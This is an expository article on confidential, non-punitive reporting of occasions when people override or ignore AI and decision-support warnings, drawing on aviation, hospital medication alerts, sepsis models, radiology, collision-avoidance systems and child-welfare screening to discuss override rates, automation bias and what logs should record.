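# Confidential, non-punitive reporting of overrides and ignored warnings in AI-assisted decisions

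## What is reported, and where the idea comes from

Confidential, non-punitive reporting of overrides is a safety practice in which an organisation invites staff to describe occasions when they rejected or disregarded an AI system's recommendation, score or warning while making a decision. The organisation keeps their names confidential and promises not to discipline them based on their reports. The aim is to find faults in the system, in the surrounding work or in how people rely on the system before anyone is seriously harmed. Aviation has collected reports of this kind since the 1970s, and hospitals adopted the idea later. The practice is new for AI, and much of it is still at the proposal stage.

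Suppose a hospital uses a machine-learning model to score patients for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and displays a warning whenever the score passes a threshold. A doctor on a surgical ward sees the warning for the tenth time in a week. The previous nine patients had a fast pulse and a mild fever because they had just had surgery, and none of them had sepsis. She closes the tenth warning and goes on with what she was doing.

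An override is a decision to proceed against a system's recommendation or warning, as when a clinician reads a warning, judges it wrong and goes ahead anyway. An ignored warning is any alert that the user closed, left unread or did not act on, whether or not the user judged it wrong. Hospital software may record the same click whether the clinician judged the warning wrong or closed it unread. Clinicians also probably pay less attention to the tenth warning than to the first. This decline in response after many irrelevant warnings is called alert fatigue.

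Automation bias is the opposite failing, the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The same doctor would show it if the model gave a patient a low score and she sent him home even though a nurse had pointed out a worrying blood test. The records would show no override, because she agreed with the system. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when people approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may have become a formality.

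Suppose the tenth patient does have sepsis, and a nurse notices an hour later, in time to prevent harm. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. It is also a low-severity event, one that caused little or no harm and falls below the threshold for mandatory reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that legal duties to report generally apply to severe events such as deaths and serious injuries.

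The first nine dismissals endangered nobody, so they were not even near misses. Wei and Heim use "incident" only for events that caused or could have caused harm, and "hazard" for a dangerous condition of the system itself. Nine correct dismissals of the same warning may point to a hazard, perhaps a threshold that does not suit surgical patients. A scheme that collects overrides therefore covers more than incident reporting normally does.

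### Names and punishment

The hospital's log records ten clicks and the time of each. The doctor could add her reasons and say that she no longer reads the warning, but she will think about what could happen to her if she admits that. Fear of being identified, and of the reprisals that may follow, is a primary reason people do not report, according to Wei and Heim. Organisations respond by promising to keep the reporter's name confidential and not to punish her for what she reports.

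The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but keeps the reporter's identity from others, so a safety officer can call the doctor and ask what else was on the screen. In an anonymous report, the reporter's identity is hidden from the recipient too. Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make a follow-up investigation impossible, and that reporters still fear being identified. On a ward with four doctors, the details of the case may be enough to identify the reporter.

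A de-identified report has had names and other identifying details removed before it is shared; some guidance calls it "blinded". Confidential reports often become de-identified ones. Writers on the subject use these terms loosely. UND's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes aviation's reports as anonymous, but the best-known American scheme, run by NASA, receives reporters' names and then removes them.

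Non-punitive reporting is a rule that, within stated limits, an organisation will not use a report to discipline the person who made it. Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, gives an example of these limits in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once clipped the corner of restricted airspace because another radio call cut across the instruction to stay out, and he misheard it as clearance to enter. He reported himself to NASA, whose scheme protected his identity. Because he filed promptly, he also got limited immunity for the inadvertent violation.

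A promise of this kind covers the report, but evidence of the event can also reach the employer in other ways. In the sepsis case, the employer already has the click in its log, and a patient's family may complain. A hospital that means its promise therefore has to say what it will do with evidence from other sources. The promise normally excludes reckless or deliberate conduct, which many organisations separate from honest error under a policy known as just culture. It also does not bind a court. The argument for leniency is easiest to make for near misses. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not suffer for it, because no harm followed.

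They also explain why organisations can rarely use the same reporting channel for both learning and punishment. The two aims require opposite designs, because a voluntary scheme that passes reports to an authority with the power to fine will deter the people whose knowledge it needs.

### The case for collecting events that hurt nobody

Low-severity events are much more common than serious ones. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 percent did minor or temporary harm and under 1 percent did major harm. They also cite an estimate that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. A hospital that waits for major harm will therefore have very few cases to study. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter that surveys reporting schemes across industries, adds that near misses are also worth studying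 because they show what prevented the accident. In the sepsis case, a nurse prevented it, and the hospital would want to know whether she was there by design or by luck.

The numerical form of the argument goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who studied American insurance data in the 1930s. He counted 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* recounts. Frank Bird later analysed 1.5 million reported incidents and proposed that for every serious injury there were 10 minor injuries, 30 events with property damage and 600 with no visible damage. Safety managers drew these figures as a pyramid and concluded that reducing the less serious events at the base would also reduce the serious injuries at the top.

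That conclusion depends on two assumptions: that the ratio between the layers stays roughly fixed, and that minor and serious events arise in the same ways. The second is known as the common cause hypothesis.

The fixed ratio has not matched the data well. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives figures for American railways from 1997 to 2000. Direct employees had 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, or about 284 injuries per death. Contractors had 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or about 47 per death (the chapter gives 77, but its counts do not support that). Contractors may do more dangerous work, or they may be more reluctant to report injuries, and the ratio alone cannot separate the two explanations. Comparisons of override reports between two wards would have the same ambiguity.

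Later evidence supports this. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things ...* (2024), a study of construction injuries, calls the evidence against a fixed ratio very strong and finds that low- and high-severity injuries differ in their immediate causes. Safe Work Australia, the national workplace safety agency, counted an average of 47,237 serious compensation claims a year for "body stressing", mostly muscular strain, and reports a stark contrast between the causes of such claims and the causes of deaths. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that rates of serious injury and death fell much more slowly over a decade than rates of lesser injury. If preventing sprains were enough to prevent deaths, the rates should have fallen at more similar speeds.

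The evidence on shared causes is more mixed. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes the best-known challenge, Linda Wright's analysis of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railway staff. Wright separated near misses, such as a train that slid past its platform, from unsafe acts, such as a driver doing a braking test at reduced speed, which made the result useless for normal running. Remote organisational and managerial factors made up 54 percent of the causes of unsafe acts but 30 percent of the causes of near misses. Technical faults made up 1 percent of the causes of unsafe acts and 21 percent of the causes of near misses. The causes clearly differ, but both groups are minor events, so the comparison cannot show that minor events and accidents have different causes. Wright did compare minor events with accidents in her doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and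 incidents*, and found "qualified support" for the common cause hypothesis.

Other tests also give some support to the common cause hypothesis. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied trains on Dutch railways that had passed a stop signal and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, mapped the factors that contributed to the danger and those that contained it in 16 French investigation reports. They also found support for the hypothesis, but the sample is small and the factors may interact differently in near misses and accidents.

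Much of this disagreement comes from what each study compared. The Dutch study looked at only one type of event, trains running past a red signal. The construction and Australian figures combine all types of workplace events, from strained backs to fatal falls. It is reasonable to expect shared causes within one type of event, but not across all types.

None of these studies concerned decisions made with an AI system, so whether their findings apply to such decisions is a matter of argument. Repeated dismissals of one model's warning for one kind of patient are a single type of event, which favours learning from them. Alert fatigue adds a connection that the pyramid leaves out. The nine false warnings matter even if they don't share a cause with the tenth, true one, because the doctor learned from them to close it.

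The objection still limits how an organisation can use the reports. It can use them to find and repair particular faults, but it cannot treat the number of overrides as a forecast of serious harm, or a fall in that number as proof that patients are safer. A thousand closed pop-ups about duplicate prescriptions do not show how often the sepsis model misses a dying patient. Rare, severe failures need a separate search based on how badly an event could have ended rather than the number of reports.

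### From aviation to hospitals to AI

Aviation put Heinrich's idea into practice through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The rules for sharing safety information are still changing. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that the regulator issued an order in October 2026 protecting certain safety information that industry groups provide voluntarily.

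Medicine took up incident reporting later than aviation. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* describes aviation and nuclear power as far ahead of health care in monitoring safety, and traces their habit of studying small incidents to Heinrich. Around 2000, the US National Academy of Sciences recommended a nationwide reporting system that would begin with hospitals and, unlike the voluntary aviation model, be mandatory. Around the same time, the physicians Paul Barach and Stephen Small described in the *BMJ* what medicine could learn from near-miss reporting in other industries.

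The proposal to use aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting as a guide for AI came in May 2023, in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, wanted incentives for developers, designers and deployers of AI to share their near misses. Shrishak noted that existing catalogues of AI incidents draw on press coverage, and journalists cover harm that has already happened, so the catalogues contain little about how people prevented serious incidents.

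Others have built on the same model. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, inspired partly by the aviation system. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining voluntary and mandatory reports. In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the NASA system as a precedent. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) noted that the exchange would offer no formal legal protection to companies that disclose, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance behind it.

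It is uncertain whether the aviation model would work in other fields. American railways copied it, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of some 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim give reasons to expect similar trouble with AI: developers compete and guard their data, the harms occur across many industries, and the labour unions that help run some aviation programmes barely exist in AI firms. These are mostly obstacles to a shared national system. A hospital can ask its own doctors about a tool on its wards without a rival's cooperation, and Wei and Heim suggest that reporting systems close to users may need lower thresholds to catch low-severity events. The proposals since 2023 have also dealt chiefly with what developers and deployers should disclose, and only marginally with users such as the doctor who closes a warning.

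### From event to correction

An event can enter the process when the software automatically logs the closed warning or when the doctor sends a report. Somebody then does triage, an initial sorting of reports by urgency and by who should examine them. If the tenth patient is still on the ward and untreated, the patient's care comes before any analysis.

A reviewer next calls the doctor, asks what she saw and why she closed the warning, and removes her name from the account before passing it on. Colleagues compare the account with similar events from the log and other reports, classify it, and determine whether the problem lies in the model's threshold, the way the ward uses the warning, or the doctor's own habits. The hospital can choose a remedy only after this analysis. In a perspective article, not an experimental study, Kasneci and Kasneci list possible remedies, including new tests of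 the system, changes to the interface, revised policies and guidance for users.

The first fix someone thinks of may be a poor one. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reproduces an account from a pilot who landed with the wheels up because new noise-cancelling headphones had blocked the sound of the warning horn. The pilot recommended taking off one earpiece before landing. Another pilot, reporting to the equivalent British scheme, complained that wearing a headset over only one ear was a significant risk to flight safety. Neither pilot was in a position to solve the problem of headphones that silence an alarm, which is the responsibility of whoever designs or buys them.

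After the change, the hospital has to check the result and tell the people who reported. For the sepsis model, this means counting how many warnings doctors still close and how many true cases they catch in time. The first count isn't useful alone, because switching the model off would also bring it to zero.

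## What an override or an ignored warning does and does not show

Whether an override was a mistake depends on whether the system was right, and the log that records the click seldom contains that information. The system can be right or wrong, and the user can follow or override it, which makes four cases. For the sepsis warning they look like this:

| | The doctor follows the warning | The doctor overrides the warning |
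|---|---|---|
| The patient has sepsis | She starts treatment in time. The log shows an accepted warning. | Treatment starts late. The log shows an override. |
| The patient does not have sepsis | She gives antibiotics that the patient does not need. The log shows an accepted warning. | She spares the patient a needless treatment. The log shows an override. |

The log records an override the same way whether the doctor read the warning and judged it a false alarm or dismissed it unread. If overrides increase, doctors may be getting better at spotting false alarms, or they may have stopped reading the warnings.

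The absence of a warning is also a kind of advice. A doctor who treats a patient for sepsis despite a low score has rejected that advice, but the software will probably not count her decision as an override because she had no warning to close.

It can also be hard to tell whether a warning was right. A warning about two drugs may be accurate but irrelevant to the patient, and a patient may be harmed even when the clinician had good reasons to override the warning. Reviewers therefore tend to judge an override by what the clinician could have known at the time. This is fairer to the clinician, but it makes the result depend on the reviewers' criteria.

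### One override rate, two kinds of user

Suppose that clinicians make 10,000 decisions with the help of a system, and that 100 of these decisions are dangerous. The system flags 90 of the dangerous decisions (90 percent) and 891 of the 9,900 safe ones (9 percent). Even at these rates, only 90 of its 981 alerts, about 9 percent, are correct, because safe decisions are so much more common.

Suppose users override 90 percent of the alerts, or about 883. They may be recognising every true warning, or they may be closing alerts at random.

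| | Perfect discrimination | Overriding at random |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 883 | 883 |
| True warnings overridden | 0 | 81 |
| False warnings overridden | 883 | 802 |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 100% | 91% |

Both groups have the same override rate, although one missed no true warnings and the other ignored nine in ten. A reviewer who examined only the random group's overrides would find 91 percent of them correct, as the last row shows, and might conclude that the users were doing well. The figure is that high because almost all the alerts are false, so even an override made at random is usually correct. To find out what share of true warnings users missed, the reviewer has to count all the true warnings, including those that users accepted.

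A very high override rate is informative, however, because if it exceeds the share of alerts that are false, users must have overridden some true warnings. In the example, 891 alerts (90.8 percent) are false, so at an override rate of 95 percent users would have overridden at least 41 true warnings. Hospitals rarely know what share of their alerts are false, and they can estimate it only by checking a sample of alerts against patients' records.

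### Checking medication alerts against patients' records

Most research in which reviewers judged overrides concerns medication alerts, which appear when a clinician prescribes a drug that may be unsafe for the patient. The systems that produce these alerts generally apply fixed rules and do not learn from data.

An override rate reveals little about whether the overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. In one of the intensive care studies, clinicians overrode about 87 percent of drug-interaction alerts, and reviewers judged none of those overrides appropriate. In another, clinicians overrode 91.9 percent, and reviewers judged 82 percent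 of the overrides appropriate.

Clinicians who override more alerts can also make better override decisions. Intensive-care clinicians overrode 97.1 percent of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and reviewers approved 87.5 percent of those overrides. In an outpatient study, clinicians overrode 78.2 percent of alerts of the same kind, and reviewers approved only 29.4 percent of the overrides. Some of this difference probably comes from the reviewers, because each research team wrote its own criteria, although reviewers within a study agreed closely with one another.

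Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 American primary-care practices whose managers had already removed many of the less useful drug-interaction alerts. Prescribers still overrode 60 percent of those that remained. The researchers took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each. They judged 158 of the 496 inappropriate, or 32 percent. Many of these drug combinations could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage the heart. The 32 percent does not describe prescribers in general, because the sample came from the heaviest overriders. But 37 of the 62 had at least three inappropriate overrides among their eight, so a few careless individuals cannot account for the total.

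An override can also be reasonable when the clinician makes it but become unsafe later. In 121 of the overrides that Slight and colleagues judged appropriate, the prescriber had said they would monitor the patient, but the records showed that they did so in only 43.

Pharmacists at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany assessed the alerts themselves rather than the overrides (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*). They checked 647 alerts from a rule-based system, which had classed almost all of them as severe, and found 535 correct in content but only 105 relevant to the patient. For example, candesartan and spironolactone, two drugs that lower blood pressure, can together raise potassium to a dangerous level. The pharmacists rated that warning correct but irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

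If the Erlangen doctors had overridden exactly the alerts that the pharmacists considered wrong or irrelevant, their override rate for this group would have been 84 percent with no errors. The proportion of correct alerts that were relevant ranged from 9.1 percent in one department to 40.9 percent in another, so an override rate that would be harmless in the first could be alarming in the second.

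The override rate at a hospital in Alabama is harder to defend. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9 percent and accepted 1,074. Either at most about 1 percent of the alerts deserved attention, or clinicians overrode some that did. Many were unnecessary, since in 70 percent of cases the patient had received the same drug before. But clinicians overrode 98.5 percent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same as the 98.9 percent for milder ones. Physicians also told the researchers that they anticipate the false alerts and pick a meaningless reason to get past them.

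Comparing override rates for severe and mild alerts takes little work because no one has to review individual cases. Users who read the alerts should normally override the severe ones less often. Similar rates do not prove that users are neglecting the alerts, because nearly all the severe alerts may be false too, but they are a good reason for the hospital to review a sample of cases.

The design of an alert also affects how often users override it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a rule-based system at a specialist hospital in Shanghai. Doctors could pass a "reminder" without doing anything. For a "warning" they had to change the prescription or give a reason, and for a "mandatory" alert they had to change it. The system stopped 0.99 percent of prescriptions with reminders, 54.2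 percent of those with warnings and 96.91 percent of those with mandatory alerts. The levels covered different faults, so design does not explain the whole difference. But a hospital can lower its override rate by making alerts harder to dismiss, whether or not the alerts are correct.

A change in the rules can also make doctors appear more careful. In April 2024 the Shanghai pharmacists rewrote the dosing rule for a children's nasal spray, which produced thousands of new alerts that doctors mostly accepted. The share of flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22 percent in March to 40 percent in May.

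Other overrides happen because the alert appears at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that appears when a physician opens the medication list before the pharmacist has finished with it.

### Disagreements with learned models

For learned models, the best evidence comes from radiology, where researchers compare the model's output with the radiologist's report. A disagreement differs from an override because the radiologist may not have looked at the output, but it raises the same question of who was right, and the answers vary widely.

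*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared a model with the original reports on 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546. A chest radiologist reviewed the discrepancies and sided with the report in all but two scans. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with a brittle-bone disease, five or more radiologists contradicted the model in 86 instances and were right in 76.

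Elsewhere, when the model and the radiologist disagreed, the model was right about as often as the radiologist. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* examined 1,143 cases in which radiologists could choose to consult a fracture-detection model. Their readings differed from the model's in 144 cases. The totals of correct readings imply that the model was right in 76 of these and the radiologists in 68. The model found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the model missed.

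Whether an override is likely to be right also depends on the experience of the person making it. In a Singapore study of mammograms, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the model was right in 55 percent of its disagreements with consultants and 67 percent of its disagreements with junior residents. Consultants' overrides were therefore more likely to be right than junior residents' overrides, but even consultants were wrong slightly more often than right when they disagreed with the model.

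Part of the variation comes from what each study counted. The lung study treated any difference in the number, size or location of nodules as a discrepancy, while the fracture studies asked whether a bone was broken. An organisation that logs disagreements also has to decide what counts as one, and a broad definition will fill its log with trivial differences.

The largest of these comparisons, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), analysed 93,326 X-rays from five NHS trusts in England. The model and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 of them, or 30 percent. Experts reviewed 26,505 of the disagreements and found nothing to act on in 21,511 and something to act on in 4,994. (The paper gives the second figure as 6,750, but this seems to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) In 672 cases the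 experts suspected lung cancer, and 232 diagnoses of lung cancer followed. Another 57 followed in the group where the experts had found nothing to act on, so even an expert review does not always establish whether the model or the report was right.

There is more evidence on how often users ignore alerts from sepsis models than on whether they were right to ignore them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. The article attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to faults in the model.

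Some of the ignored alerts may have been true but redundant. The model's reported performance fell from 87 percent to 63 percent when evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently detecting the clinicians' own suspicion. A doctor who closes such an alert because she has already ordered antibiotics has done no harm, but her decision will look like a dangerous override to a reviewer who checks only whether the patient had sepsis.

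### Pilots and child-welfare screeners

Pilots have much less freedom than doctors to override a warning. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that issues instructions, known as resolution advisories, to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The system works by fixed logic, and pilots must follow its advisories promptly and accurately. A pilot's failure to follow one should therefore be easier to interpret than a hospital doctor's decision to close a pop-up alert.

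Even counting the failures is hard. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories in a year of European radar data. They first compared each aircraft's vertical speed with published thresholds eight seconds after the advisory, and found that pilots had followed 38 percent of the assessable advisories and done the opposite in 34 percent. When they then allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and set a realistic limit on how quickly the aircraft could change its vertical speed, the figures became 55 percent and 1 percent.

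In most cases where pilots seemed to disobey, they had complied late. An aircraft that is climbing fast when the pilot receives an instruction to level off will still be climbing some seconds later. Hospital software that counts ignored warnings also needs a time limit, so it can mistakenly count late responses as ignored warnings. If a doctor closes a sepsis warning, examines the patient and orders antibiotics 20 minutes later, a log with a ten-minute limit will record that she ignored the warning.

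Michalski and Drozdowski also found that, in close encounters, pilots who followed an instruction to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 407 feet (only four encounters). The average was 295 feet when the response was too weak (12 encounters) and 60 feet when the pilot did the opposite (two encounters). For instructions to stop climbing, pilots classed as doing the opposite had a larger average gap than those who complied, 872 feet against 615, which the report also attributes to late responses. FlightGlobal noted that EUROCONTROL, the agency behind the study, considered it "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses had reduced safety.

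Radar also cannot show why a pilot did not comply. *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA. In the survey, 15 percent of advisories were not followed, much lower than the radar figures, perhaps because pilots do not regard a slow or weak response as a failure to comply. The main reason, which only the pilots could have supplied, was that they could see the other aircraft (45 percent of cases). Radar data did help to check the common belief that pilots disregard advisories mainly at low altitude, where other aircraft are easier to see. The data showed that pilots also failed to follow many advisories at high altitude.

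Child-welfare screeners have more discretion, and a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to sort their decisions into the four cases. Screeners there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. A statistical model trained on past cases gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Some reports with very high scores were also labeled "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject them. The fault fed wrong data into the model, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low.

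In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Workers had sent for investigation 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They noticed some of the errors but followed most of the mistaken labels.

They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The investigations supported their judgement, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and to 15 percent of the others.

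In this study, a score is wrong if it differs from the one the model should have produced, even if it reflects the child's risk accurately. A worker may have heard something on the call that justified investigating a family with a mistaken label, so the 57 percent is an upper limit on how often workers gave in to automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught errors because they could still consult the call and the family's records, and because they had learned the job before the model was in use. They leave open whether workers hired later would do as well.

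An override can also reflect prejudice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use risk scores, cites a sentencing study in which a defendant's race, age and employment all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. It also cites evidence that some judges outperform the algorithm. An average across all the judges in a courthouse would hide both findings.

### Wrong advice that people accept

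A scheme that collects only overrides will miss automation bias, even if staff are willing to report, because people who accept wrong advice usually do not know there is anything to report.

People can accept wrong advice by acting on a false warning, which researchers call an error of commission, or by failing to act because the system gave no warning, which they call an error of omission. In the worked example, the users who override at random accept 98 alerts, of which 89 are false, and none of these mistakes appears as an override. The system also fails to flag ten dangerous decisions. If users go ahead with all ten because they saw no warning, the override rate does not change.

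People often accept false warnings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second of two radiologists corrected a model's false findings on mammograms for 29 of 46 large benign calcium deposits, 81 of 177 small ones and only 9 of 42 benign masses. Across the three types, 146 of 265 false findings went uncorrected. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

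An override log omits cases in which the model and the clinician agree, and these omissions can be serious. Doctors eventually diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients in the trial by Woznitza and colleagues. The model and the radiologist had both marked the X-ray as abnormal in 450 of them, only the model had in 53, and only the radiologist had in 22. Both had marked it as normal in the remaining 33, so a review of overrides would not have included those patients. They waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had marked the X-ray as abnormal. Not all 33 were errors, since an early tumour may not be visible on an X-ray.

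Medication systems leave similar gaps. Bauer and colleagues found that the Erlangen pharmacists made 244 interventions to correct or improve patients' prescriptions, 158 of which did not come from an alert.

Attempts to reduce alert fatigue can widen the gap. Many hospitals mute a patient's sepsis alerts for a time after the first one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this for a later version of the Epic model. Patients who developed sepsis had often set off false alerts earlier, so muting hid the later warnings that mattered. The model's score for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

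The effect of accepted advice is hard to measure because a doctor who follows a warning, whether correct or incorrect, might have made the same decision without it. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. To measure how often advice changes decisions, a hospital could ask clinicians to record their own judgement in a sample of cases before they see the model's output.

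It could also check a sample of accepted and unflagged decisions against what later happened to the patients, and invite staff to report advice they followed and later found to be wrong. The doctor who sent a patient home because of a low sepsis score could make such a report only if someone told her the patient had come back.

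## Recording overrides automatically and asking for reasons

To judge an override of the sepsis warning, a reviewer needs to know the model's score, what the doctor saw, what she did next and whether the patient had sepsis. Software can collect nearly all of this automatically, but it can't collect her reasons, so hospitals also ask for those, with uneven results.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people review many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. A doctor who closes a false warning is exercising real-time oversight, but people can't carry out systemic oversight without a usable record of her decision.

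### What to record

Recording starts when the model produces a score, before anyone sees it. The software stores the score, the threshold, the model's version and the patient data behind the calculation. Without the patient data, a reviewer may have no reason to suspect that a warning was faulty. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule at a Boston hospital group that was meant to warn doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium. It also fired when the potassium field contained a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means the blood sample was damaged.

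The version matters because hospitals keep changing their systems. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, describe an alert for anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a class of antidepressant. To make it easier to take a screenshot, staff altered the alert so that it fired for every adult, then released that version by mistake. It appeared in 2,042 patient encounters within four hours. Without version numbers, a reviewer would find a burst of overrides that morning with no explanation.

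Next, the software stores the message as the user saw it and records whether it was an interruptive alert, one that stops the user's work until she answers it. When one of the hospital groups in Rubins and colleagues' study introduced rule-based sepsis alerts, clinicians constantly complained that their patients were not septic and that the reasons for the alerts were unclear. The team rewrote the alerts to show each patient's risk factors, vital signs and laboratory values. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians informally reported that they were better. Overriding the old message is therefore different evidence from overriding the new one, even at the same level of risk.

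The software then records which button the user pressed and when, and separately what she finally decided. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the button pressed is an unreliable guide to the final decision. The study covered 1,243 firings of a rule-based alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. When doctors used the alert to place an order for a new ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, they then signed the order only 33 percent of the time. Other doctors apparently dismissed the alert and followed its advice later. Doctors who saw the alert overrode or deferred it 74 percent of the time, yet they signed orders in line with its advice in 49.9 percent of cases. In a comparison group, where the software ran the alert without displaying it, doctors signed such orders in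 34.6 percent of cases.

The outcome comes last, sometimes months later, and somebody has to link it to the original event. For the tenth sepsis warning, a minimal record might look like this:

| What the software records | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and user | Event 20417; user code 4F7; surgical resident |
| System and version | Sepsis model 3.2; alert text 5 |
| Patient data used | Pulse 112; temperature 38.1 °C; no lactate result |
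| Output | Score 0.71; threshold 0.60 |
| What the user saw | Interruptive alert, "High risk of sepsis: fast pulse, fever", at 03:10:04 |
| Response | Closed at 03:10:06; no reason given |
| Final decision | Antibiotics ordered at 04:12, after a nurse's call |
| Later outcome | Sepsis confirmed by chart review on day 3; patient recovered |

The doctor closed the warning two seconds after it appeared, which suggests that she did not read it, but she had seen the same message nine times that week and could have recognised it at a glance. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that people should be able to reconstruct an act of oversight from the record, not merely confirm that a human was involved. The record above partly allows this, but it doesn't show whether the doctor was alone on the ward or had three other alarms to answer.

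The software should also keep the scores that triggered no warning, since otherwise nobody can look for the patients it missed. When a language model writes a paragraph that the user edits, the software has to store the request, the model's full original text and the user's changes, and the organisation has to decide how large a change counts as an override.

### Menus and what people choose from them

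Hospital software commonly collects reasons for overrides in three ways. A menu of ready-made explanations, called reason codes, takes a click or two. A free-text field takes longer but lets the user write anything. A feedback button opens a form for comments about the alert itself, and the user has to interrupt her work to fill it in.

Asking for a reason at every override can take up a lot of doctors' time when alerts are frequent. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where a rule-based system generated 4.4 million medication alerts in 31 months. Doctors overrode 95.2 percent of them. Each time, the software asked them to choose a reason from a menu, then offered a free-text field. If each choice took three seconds, doctors would have spent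 about 3,500 hours on the menu.

The hospitals learned very little from the recorded reasons. For 37.7 percent of the overridden alerts, the recorded reason was "no overridden reason selected", which the software accepted as an answer. For another 43.4 percent, it was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. Doctors or pharmacists chose "reviewed drug interaction" about 332,000 times, but only about 310,000 drug-interaction alerts were overridden, so at least 21,000 of these answers were given for other types of alerts.

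Users entered free text for under 0.5 percent of overrides, and 68 percent of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". About one override in a thousand therefore had an intelligible comment.

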